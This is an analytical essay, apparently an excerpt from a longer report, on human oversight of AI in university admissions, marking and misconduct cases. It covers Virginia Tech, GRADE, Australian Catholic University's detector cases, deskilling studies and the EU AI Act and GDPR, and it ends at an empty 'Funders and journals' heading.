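In July 2025, Virginia Tech (2025) announced a new way to score application essays, after a record 57,622 people had applied for the previous intake. Applicants answer four questions in up to 120 words each. Two people used to score each answer on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and one AI model score each answer, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. Gecker (2025) reports in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that the model is an LLM trained on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric.

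The AI produces only a score. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), this score is used to confirm the human reader's, and admissions staff make every final decision. The AI's score can therefore lead to a review by another person but can't accept or refuse anyone, which reverses the usual arrangement of a person checking a machine. The FAQs don't specify whether the first reader sees the AI's score before giving her own. If she does, agreement between the two scores means much less. The FAQs also don't explain how an applicant could see or appeal the scores.

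The lower threshold makes the check stricter. Two readers who gave an answer 5 and 9 used to count as agreeing. Now, if the reader gives a 5 and the model gives an 8, another person reads the answer. But the rule catches only disagreements, and the model learned from past readers, so it may share their biases. If those readers undervalued answers about paid work, for example, the new reader and the model might both give one a 5, and nobody would look at it again. Virginia Tech could test for this by sending a random 2 per cent of the agreed answers to another person. At two minutes an answer, this would take about 150 hours a year.

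Juan Espinoza, the vice provost who runs admissions, told Gecker that the AI saves at least 8,000 hours. This looks like a calculation rather than a measurement, since one person would need about 7,700 hours to read the roughly 230,000 answers that the 57,622 applicants wrote. The figure leaves out the time that people spend on disagreements. If a fifth of the answers needed a second person, the saving would fall by about 1,500 hours, though the old system needed some third readings too. Dnes.bg's *AI чете есета, подпомага за подбора на студенти в САЩ*, a Bulgarian news report on the first cycle, also puts the saving so far at 8,000 hours and adds that the university planned to announce decisions about a month early.

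Neither account gives the number of disagreements or how often the second person sided with the AI. Those figures would be the best evidence of whether the check works. The abstract of Espinoza and Pacheco's (2026) conference session, in *Admissions in the Age of AI*, gives lessons from building the system but no results either.

In *Humans And AI Collaborate To Review College Admission Essays*, an interview first published in Forbes, Espinoza says the university's researchers found the model as effective as a person. The closest published evidence is *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, an earlier study co-written by Louis Hickman, who leads Virginia Tech's research team. The researchers trained language models on human ratings of seven personal qualities in 3,131 applicant essays. The models reproduced the ratings across demographic groups,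 and in a national sample of 309,594 their scores improved predictions of who would graduate within six years. The study's essays and models were different from Virginia Tech's, but a link to graduation is better evidence than agreement with readers because it doesn't depend on the readers being right.

Any such model may also lose value as applicants change how they write. The Daily Tar Heel (2025), the student newspaper of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, learned from contract documents that the university had used software since 2019 to score the grammar and writing quality of essays. The university has since stopped. According to CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026), a spokesperson said the scores had become less useful because so many applicants now used AI writing tools. Virginia Tech scores answers for their fit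 with its mission instead of their grammar, which may help, but a chatbot can also write about service to others.

### A score before anyone reads the file

From 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began its review of PhD applicants with a score out of five from an AI system called GRADE. A faculty member and a graduate student had trained the system on past admissions decisions, so the score predicted how likely the committee was to approve an applicant. According to Inside Higher Ed, words such as "best" and "research" in a recommendation letter could raise the score, while "good" and "class" could lower it. A degree from a university that the department's faculty considered elite also helped.

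GRADE showed which factors had most affected each score and let the committee review applicants in descending order of predicted quality. At least one faculty member still reviewed every application and could overrule the score. But some applications had only one reviewer, whereas the faculty had previously made several passes through the pool. The developers reported that GRADE cut reviewing time by 74 per cent.

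The university maintained that GRADE only organised decisions and never made them. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, argued that hearing an algorithm's verdict inevitably biases how a person reads the file. A reviewer working down the list would know roughly what GRADE had predicted before reading the file, which invites automation bias. By contrast, a reader at Virginia Tech who scores first can't be influenced this way. Syracuse University is now adopting an order closer to GRADE's. Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions* reports that AI will conduct the first review of transcripts and attach a short summary to each application, though staff will still review every application and make every decision.

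GRADE's developers also noted that the model gave race and gender zero weight when both were included as inputs, and they took this as evidence that the committee's decisions were neutral. This is weak evidence, because a zero weight shows only that gender added nothing to the prediction once the model had the other details, and those details can carry the same information. Critics cited women's colleges, which the system might undervalue, and recommendation letters that call women "caring" more often than "assertive".

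Few people had heard of GRADE until its developers gave a talk at Maryland in December 2020, so applicants could hardly have appealed against their scores. According to the AI Incident Database, the department tweeted that day that it had phased the system out, citing the potential to encode bias. A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that GRADE had become too difficult to maintain. Both reasons may be true, but the public criticism probably wasn't the cause, since Texas Standard's *UT quietly ends use of algorithm to evaluate computer science PhD applicants* dates the end to early 2020. Manish Raghavan, a researcher on algorithmic bias, was surprised to see no sign of an audit comparing scores across demographic groups. Without one, nobody can tell whether good applicants were rejected because of GRADE during the seven years it was used.

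### Two rules for marking

Universities also disagree about whether an examiner should work from an AI's mark. Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, an article by Biranchi Poudyal of Charles Darwin University, contrasts the rules at two Australian universities. The University of Melbourne allows AI to support staff in evaluating students' work if staff review the output and remain responsible for the academic judgment. The University of Sydney bars AI-driven marks and grades in summative assessment, which counts towards a student's result. It permits approved AI tools for feedback and for formative assessment, which is meant to help students learn.

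Under Melbourne's rule, the lecturer can overrule anything the AI suggests, but the rule works only if she really reviews it. Poudyal imagines a tool that first helps a lecturer to write feedback and then, after an update, also proposes the grade and a reason for it. The lecturer still clicks "Confirm", though the software has already suggested what to confirm. (Whether such an update needs fresh approval is a matter for university policy.)

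A student who disputes that grade may be in a difficult position, for example in England and Wales, where the exemption for academic judgment would apply. If the examiner spent ten seconds on the script, she exercised little judgment for the exemption to protect, but the student may have no way to prove this. A record of the examiner's own mark, made before she saw the AI's, would help to settle the question.

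Recent studies differ on how closely AI marks match human ones. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested GPT and Llama models without training them for the task and found relatively weak agreement. The models tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did. *Comparing English Essay Scoring*, which used 1,244 essays by non-native speakers, reports a correlation of 0.58 between ChatGPT-4o's scores and human ones. If AI and human marks at a university had the same correlation, with equal averages and a standard deviation of eight points each, about one script in six would get an AI mark at least ten points away from the examiner's, which is a whole grade band in many universities.

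Other results are better. *Judging the Judges* found that an LLM was about as severe as a human expert and agreed well with the expert's scores. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, GPT-4o scored school pupils' evaluations of scientific evidence using a rubric and worked examples. It agreed with people about as closely as human raters agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.73 to 0.75). When the researchers took the context out of the prompts and removed human oversight, kappa fell to −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The same model can therefore be a good marker or a useless one depending on how people set it up, though the drop doesn't show how much the oversight contributed, because the researchers changed both at once. A department should test its own arrangement on scripts that two examiners have already marked independently, and check whether the AI differs from them more than they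 differ from each other.

Sydney's distinction between marks and feedback has some support. Poudyal cites a comparison of human and ChatGPT feedback on 200 secondary school essays, in which the human feedback was slightly better on four of five measures. A wrong mark is also harder for a student to ignore than a poor comment, because it stays on her transcript unless someone corrects it. Sydney's ban is hard to enforce, since a lecturer can paste a script into a chatbot without anyone noticing, and more than a fifth of the reviewers surveyed under ICML's ban admitted to using an LLM. The ban is still safer for a department that hasn't tested its AI marker or its examiners' ability to catch the marker's mistakes.

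### Misconduct cases at Australian Catholic University

In April 2023 Turnitin, a company whose software many universities use to find plagiarism, released a tool to detect AI writing. Australian Catholic University (ACU, 2023) told staff that the tool would show them a percentage that students would not see. Lecturers could refer suspected cases to the Academic Integrity Team, which could dismiss them. By 2024, ACU was warning staff that the percentage could not be the sole evidence for an allegation and that the team would dismiss any case without further signs of AI use.

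This was a sensible safeguard, but ACU doesn't seem to have followed it consistently. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports on an investigation by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. Emails and other documents indicated that ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The detector classed 84 per cent of one paramedic student's essay as AI-written. When he asked for more evidence, he received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

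Students said they had to prove their own innocence. ACU's integrity officers asked them for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" during that time, which she believes was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate job. ACU's complaints and appeals team told one student that ten weeks was within the time allowed for issuing an infringement.

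Internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said that ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If 90 per cent of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 did not. Confirmed breaches could then total at most about 1,200, since about half of them did not involve AI. Adding 1,500 dismissals would still leave about 3,300 referrals unexplained. Either the internal figures are too high, as Broadley says, or many cases ended in some other way.

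ACU would not disclose how many students it had wrongly accused, and the share of cases dismissed is a poor substitute for that number. Some students whose cases were dismissed may have cheated without leaving enough evidence, and some innocent students may have accepted a penalty to get the matter over with. Bergin's interviews can't provide the number either, but they explain how the safeguard failed. The rule required more evidence, but the university had too few staff to examine the cases promptly and left students to produce the evidence themselves.

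Australian Catholic University (2025) switched the detector off on 17 March 2025 and called this a pilot. According to Bergin, ACU had found the tool ineffective and had known about problems with it for more than a year. *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, an article by the consultancy CAQA, lists ACU's concerns: the tool was unreliable, missed AI text, lacked transparency for students, and could not distinguish light AI help from text written entirely by AI. The problem may not be unique to ACU. The University of Melbourne also requires evidence beyond a Turnitin report, but students, tutors and student advocates told Farrago, a student magazine there, that staff often did not clearly distinguish a flag from evidence.

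### How a good detector still flags innocent students

A detector can be right about nearly every honest essay and still produce many false accusations. Suppose students submit 20,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000 against the rules, and the detector flags 80 per cent of the AI-written essays and 1 per cent of the honest ones. These rates are invented and don't describe Turnitin's tool. The detector flags 800 AI-written essays and 190 honest ones, so about 19 per cent of the flagged essays are honest. A panel that took the 1 per cent false-positive rate as the chance that a flagged essay is honest would underestimate that chance by a factor of about 19.

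The share of innocent students among those flagged depends heavily on how many others cheat, as the table shows for the same 20,000 essays.

| Essays written by AI | False-positive rate | AI-written essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Honest share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 160 | 198 | 55% |
| 5% | 1% | 800 | 190 | 19% |
| 20% | 1% | 3,200 | 160 | 5% |
| 5% | 4% | 800 | 760 | 49% |

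A quarter of the students a university accused could be innocent even if its detector wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of honest essays. This would happen if AI had written about 3.6 per cent of all the essays.

The risk to each student also grows with the number of essays she submits. An honest student who writes 24 essays during her degree has about a 21 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags one of a student's essays is likely to flag others written in the same style. Poudyal cites a study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL English test. The study is too old to show how current products perform, but it shows that a low average rate can hide a high one for a particular group. If half of the 190 false flags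 fell on a tenth of the honest essays, the false-flag rate for those essays would be 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Requiring further evidence helps only if that evidence separates guilty students from innocent ones. Suppose a lecturer looks for bland, formulaic writing and finds it in 80 per cent of the flagged AI-written essays but also in 60 per cent of the flagged honest ones, because the detector reacts to the same style. She would refer 640 guilty students and 114 innocent ones, so 15 per cent of those she referred would still be innocent. If she looked instead for invented references, and found them in 30 per cent of the AI-written essays and 0.5 per cent of the honest ones, she would refer 240 guilty students and about one innocent student. She would wrongly refer far fewer students, but would miss 560 guilty ones.

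She could catch some of the others by asking students to explain their arguments in person. This would work only if the interviewer knew the subject, and students at ACU complained that the staff they had to meet knew little about their degrees.

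## Surveys and long-term observation: effort and skill

Staff who question a student about her essay need to know the subject, and an examiner who checks an AI's mark needs to be able to mark. People learn both by practice, and they may get less of it once AI does most of the work. Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with automation. Short experiments can't detect it, so the evidence comes from surveys and from records of the same people's work over months or years.

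### What workers say about effort

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. Participants described three tasks each, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task alone, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate its output. For six kinds of thinking, from recalling facts to judging quality, they compared the effort the task took with the effort it would have taken without AI.

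Participants reported critical thinking in 59 per cent of the examples. The odds of reporting it fell by about half with each extra point of confidence in the AI (a coefficient of −0.69 in a logistic regression) and rose by about 30 per cent with each extra point of confidence in themselves. In most examples, participants also reported less effort than working without AI. Reports of reduced effort were least common for judging quality, where participants reported less effort in 55 per cent of examples and more in 16 per cent.

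Less effort doesn't necessarily mean worse thinking. Lee and colleagues point out that people may think just as much but with better support, hand the thinking to the AI, or think less. Some participants also seem to have confused an easier task with easier critical thinking, especially when they liked the result. If people trust AI most on easy tasks, and easy tasks need little checking, the link with confidence would appear even if everyone checked as much as they should. One participant, for example, asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and saw no need for critical thinking because the task was so simple.

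The survey cannot show lost skill, because participants answered only once and nobody tested their work. Someone who has forgotten how to spot a flawed analysis will not report the flaws she missed. Researchers would have to test the same people without AI on at least two dates to show a loss.

The reasons people gave for not thinking critically are more useful to a university. Forty-four participants mentioned lack of time, and 58 described trouble checking the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject. Eleven thought checking wasn't their job. Only 13 gave improving their skills as a reason to think critically, compared with 116 who wanted to avoid a bad outcome. These were free-text answers, so others may have cared about their skills without mentioning it. But if the output looks fine, people probably won't think critically just to improve their skills unless someone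 asks them to.

In a survey at two German research organisations, cited by Zheng and colleagues, half of the researchers used AI mainly for speed, particularly on the tasks that took up most of their time. Those tasks may be paperwork for a professor, but a doctoral student may spend most of her time reading papers and cleaning data, which is also how she learns.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

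Medicine has better records of unaided performance. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. During the later period, the centres switched the system on or off according to the date. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

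The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence of deskilling in medicine and found only this study.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop in detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists season, longer-term trends and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would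 lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients, so the study could have missed a change in why people came.

The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the fall in rates at several centres and among most of the doctors pointed to a real change in behaviour. They also said that rates fell further at centres where they had started higher. This is weak support, because a rate that was high partly by luck would tend to fall anyway.

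Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. A doctor with 28 years of experience is unlikely to forget within months how to recognise an adenoma. She may have searched less carefully on the days without AI because she had got used to waiting for its markings. In a letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the examination.

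In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials. They add that if working with AI lowers unaided performance, trials that compare doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit. A university could likewise overestimate the benefit if it compared examiners with and without AI after they had all used it for a year. It should also compare their unaided marking with their marking before they started using AI.

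### When doctors stop using AI

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after the clinics removed it. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six were experienced. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm across 5,013 examinations.

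| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Three of the six experienced doctors did better than before and three did worse.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, almost as large as the one in Poland. On average, the inexperienced doctors reached the last phase about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

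The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once people stop using AI. The Polish situation is closer to a university's, because an examiner who normally marks with AI will probably keep using it and work alone only when the system fails or a student appeals. If her skill takes a few weeks to recover, it will not return in time for the appeal.

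In the earlier example of the review rule, a reviewer who caught 60 per cent of errors gained the university £12.40 per output. If her catch rate fell by a fifth, roughly the proportional fall in Poland, the gain would drop to about £6. Review would still be worthwhile, but a university that had tested her only before her catch rate fell would value it at about twice its actual worth.

### Learning to check by doing

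A supervisor who loses a skill may recover it with practice, but a doctoral student may never have acquired it, so the two problems need different solutions. The Norwegian study provides little evidence about complete beginners, because even its inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

The limited evidence on beginners points in the other direction. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result, but it is still a reason not to assume that AI always harms learning. A system that marks growths a trainee has missed gives her immediate feedback, which may teach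 her what to look for.

A doctoral student rarely gets feedback like this from an LLM. If the AI agent in the reading study cleans the data and leaves out 90 absent pupils, nothing alerts the student to the mistake. A student who has cleaned such a file by hand has probably had to decide what to do about missing scores and may think to ask how the agent handled them, while one who has only received clean files may not know there was a decision to make.

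Direct evidence on doctoral students is scarce. Celik and Al-Hashimi offer a proposal, not data, but they note that an expert may take minutes to assess a claim that would take a novice days. A student who uses AI to save time may therefore spend much of the time saved on checking the output, or not check it. Celik and Al-Hashimi also want supervisors to distinguish what a student can produce with AI from what she understands. This matters more in the three-way supervision model because the finished chapter shows only what she can produce with AI.

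Checking an AI's work can be a way to learn. One worker in Lee's survey made sure he understood each piece of code ChatGPT gave him, so that he could write it himself next time. He could check his understanding by running the code, but a student judging whether absent pupils would have improved needs somebody to tell her when she is wrong.

A department would be sensible to have each student do one complete analysis by hand before delegating any, and to repeat this with a smaller task every year. It could then give students AI-written analyses with planted errors and go through the errors they missed. This would slow students down, and they may resent it if students elsewhere are publishing faster. Leaving the choice to each student would be easier, but the students who most need practice may be the least aware that they need it. The department should also test supervisors, since they approve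 the work.

### Skills that may safely lapse

Universities don't need to preserve every skill. van de Sande and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and can turn their attention elsewhere. They call this skill reallocation and compare it to the effect of calculators and autopilots. They say it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is unavailable, works poorly or misleads them. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work without it.

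It's unclear from the Polish figures whether the doctors missed only growths that mattered less. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they were so rare that the data can't rule out a fall of nearly half.

The comparison with calculators works for some academic tasks. Few researchers can still fit a large statistical model by hand, and this does little harm because the software makes almost no arithmetic errors. Losing the skill of formatting references could be just as harmless. But researchers still need to know how to treat missing data, because AI still makes mistakes there that look reasonable, and catching them takes much the same knowledge as doing the work. A skill can safely lapse only if nobody needs it to catch the AI's errors or to work without the AI.

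This will change as AI improves and automatic checks take over more of the work. Not every academic has to keep every skill, since a department could rely on two statisticians to check everyone's missing data. But the department would have to know it was relying on them, because in a loosely coupled university both might retire before anyone noticed.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning new doctoral students to one of two groups. One group would use AI freely from the start, and the other would do its own analyses for the first year before getting the same access. Every six months until they graduated, all the students would do two tests:

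- **Without AI:** analyse a dataset with known flaws and explain each decision to an examiner who doesn't know which group the student is in.
- **With AI:** check an AI-written analysis that contains planted errors as well as sound decisions that look odd.

If the free-use group did worse on the first test but equally well on the second, it would have lost skills that it didn't need for oversight. If it did worse on both, the university would be training people who could not oversee the systems they use. The researchers would also need to record how long the students took, whether they wrongly rejected sound work, and how quickly any lost skill returned with practice. A similar trial with supervisors would show whether experience protects against skill loss.

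The study wouldn't have to be very large. If each student's catch rate varied around the group average with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, about 75 students in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Keeping the groups apart would be harder, because many ICML reviewers used LLMs despite a ban, and doctoral students would have a whole year in which they might do the same. The researchers should therefore compare the groups as originally assigned and measure how much AI each student actually used. The AI would also improve during the study, which would change the errors students had to find. To distinguish this from a change in the students, the researchers would have to keep some of the test material fixed and update the rest.

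## Laws and funders' rules on human oversight

Examiners need practice to stay able to catch an AI's mistakes, and they need time and authority to act on them. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require universities to provide that time and authority for some of their decisions. EU data protection law already limits decisions that a machine makes alone, and funders and journals have their own rules about who is responsible for AI-assisted work.

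### University decisions that count as high-risk

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches its oversight duties to systems that it classes as high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, a non-profit organisation's copy of the legal text, lists four such uses in education:

- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, which includes marking
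- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Annex III also covers recruitment and promotion, so a system that ranks candidates for a lectureship is normally high-risk too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the list as exhaustive. The list has no entry for peer review or for approving a research analysis, so these duties do not help the supervisor in the reading study.

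Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so a supplier can't change its class by having a person approve each output. The four exceptions are narrow procedural tasks, improving work a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions, and preparing for an assessment. None applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates things like their performance or behaviour. The Commission would treat AI agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting the work among several agents.

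The guidelines are not binding, though Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence regulators. The table lists some examples from the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*.

| Decision | High-risk | Outside the class or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Evaluating applications in a way that could influence the outcome | Sorting files into undergraduate and graduate; answering questions about entry requirements |
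| Marking | Proposing grades for work that counts towards a final result | Averaging grades that examiners have already given |
| Misconduct | Watching students for signs of cheating in an exam | Checking homework for plagiarism against a database |

The homework example falls outside the class because students write homework unsupervised, not during a test. By the same reasoning, software that checks coursework for AI writing would probably fall outside it too, although the Commission's examples don't mention such software. The Act's oversight duties might then not help students in the same position as those at Australian Catholic University.

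One of the exemptions is also doubtful. If a human invigilator suspects a student and then asks an AI system to confirm the suspicion, the Commission treats the AI as improving a finished human activity. But Chanda's study of dermatologists shows that people who judge first can still be influenced. Comparing a student's typing with known cheating also looks a lot like profiling, which would rule out the exemption.

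### AI built for research

The Act exempts AI systems built specifically and used only for scientific research, according to a clause reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A model that a laboratory builds and uses only for research into the properties of new materials is therefore exempt. Any other AI system used in research is still covered, according to a recital to the Act reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

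An ordinary chatbot used to draft a paper is covered because its developer didn't build it only for science. But this makes little difference to oversight, since drafting a paper isn't a high-risk use. The exemption matters more when academics build a tool and then use it on real people. Under a similar exemption, the computer scientists at Texas who built GRADE could have studied it, but research was no longer its sole purpose once it scored actual applicants.

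### What the supplier and the university owe

Article 14 covers how a high-risk system is designed. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must make it possible for the people who oversee the system to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
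- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop it safely

These abilities correspond fairly closely to the knowledge and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. The article covers self-control and fitting intentions less fully, and these depend more on the employer. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, and not for any use in education. This omission may matter little, as a second person didn't improve checking in Skitka's experiment.

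The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Dividing duties between the supplier and the university makes sense, but both can contribute to automation bias. Even if the supplier designs a clear screen, the university can give the person using it too many files to read.

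It is also hard to tell whether anyone has complied. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but does not specify what share of errors they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer is sufficiently aware of her own bias. A supplier might add an on-screen warning about automation bias and assume that this is enough, although a "Verify" label did not help the students in Skitka's simulator.

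European standards could settle some of this, because systems built to them are presumed to comply with the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that it keeps up to date, reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027 for everything in Annex III. The reasons given in its recitals are late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new date is fixed, so universities can't count on another delay if the standards are late again.

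Under the amending law, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that enters service before the new date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private university that installed an admissions system in November 2027 might use it for years without having any of these duties, while a public one, if it counts as a public authority, would have until 2030 to comply. Suppliers update AI models often, and it isn't clear which updates would count as a significant change.

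The EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition in education since February 2025, with limited exceptions, so exam software that claims to detect guilt from a student's face is unlawful. Universities must also take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use AI systems, but the amending law clarifies that they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### A university buys an admissions-ranking system

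Suppose that in 2028 a public university in the EU buys a new system that scores and ranks 3,000 applications for 300 places on its master's courses. The head of admissions approves the final list. The system is high-risk because it evaluates applicants and could influence who gets in, and her approval doesn't change this. The table shows the main duties.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it could mean here |
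|---|---|---|
| Make it possible to override and stop the system | Supplier | Staff can move an applicant up the list or ignore the ranking |
| Let overseers understand its limits | Supplier | The instructions warn that it has seen few degrees from outside Europe |
| Assign and equip the overseers | University | The head of admissions has training, hours for the work and the right to depart from the ranking |
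| Supply suitable data, as far as it controls them | University | Staff convert foreign grades in a consistent way |
| Tell the people affected | University | The application form states that an AI system helps to assess them |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | University | A complaint can be checked against what the system did |
| Act on signs of serious risk | University | It suspends the system and informs the supplier and the regulator |

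If the university is a public authority, it must also check that the system is in the EU's database of high-risk systems, and may not use it if it isn't. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system.

Six months may be too short a time to keep the logs. An applicant refused in March might not finish an internal complaint until the autumn, and both she and the university would want the logs as evidence. The university should keep them until the last appeal is over, as far as data protection law allows.

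The duty to provide support is harder to define, because Article 26 does not specify how many hours of checking would be enough. If reading an application properly takes 15 minutes, reading 3,000 takes 750 hours. A head of admissions with 20 hours to check the ranking has 24 seconds for each applicant. Even if she is competent, trained and entitled to overrule the system, she may be unable to find a good applicant ranked 1,400th.

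These duties fall on the university, not on her personally. This gives her some protection from becoming a moral crumple zone, because a regulator would have to ask what training and time the university gave her. The university could still blame her internally.

The university also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or turns a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines. An admissions office that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants could therefore become responsible for the system's design as well as its use. A department that built its own ranking system, as the one in Texas did, would be the provider from the start.

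### When a score becomes the decision

University applicants can already rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, without waiting for the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a university place would very likely have such an effect.

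The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

According to guidance that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated under Article 22 if someone routinely applies the machine's results without any real influence on them. If any human involvement were enough to escape the rule, an organisation could avoid it by having a clerk press a button.

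In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

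The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the law would leave a gap in the borrower's legal protection, because the bank that took the formal decision couldn't explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have no obligations to her under Article 22.

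The case did not concern admissions, so applying it to them is an inference, but the same gap exists between formal authority and actual decision-making. If the supplier in the example calculates the ranking and the university nearly always follows it, the supplier may be making the decision in law, while the head of admissions has only formal authority. Both would then need to identify which exception they rely on.

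How often staff depart from the ranking is useful but inconclusive evidence of how much they rely on it. Suppose the head of admissions changes six of the 3,000 results. She may be signing whatever she receives, or the ranking may be good and she may have reached the same view from reading the files. The university could tell which if she recorded her own judgment on a sample of applications before seeing their rank. Without such a record, it would have trouble convincing a court that she gave the score little weight.

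### Funders and journals

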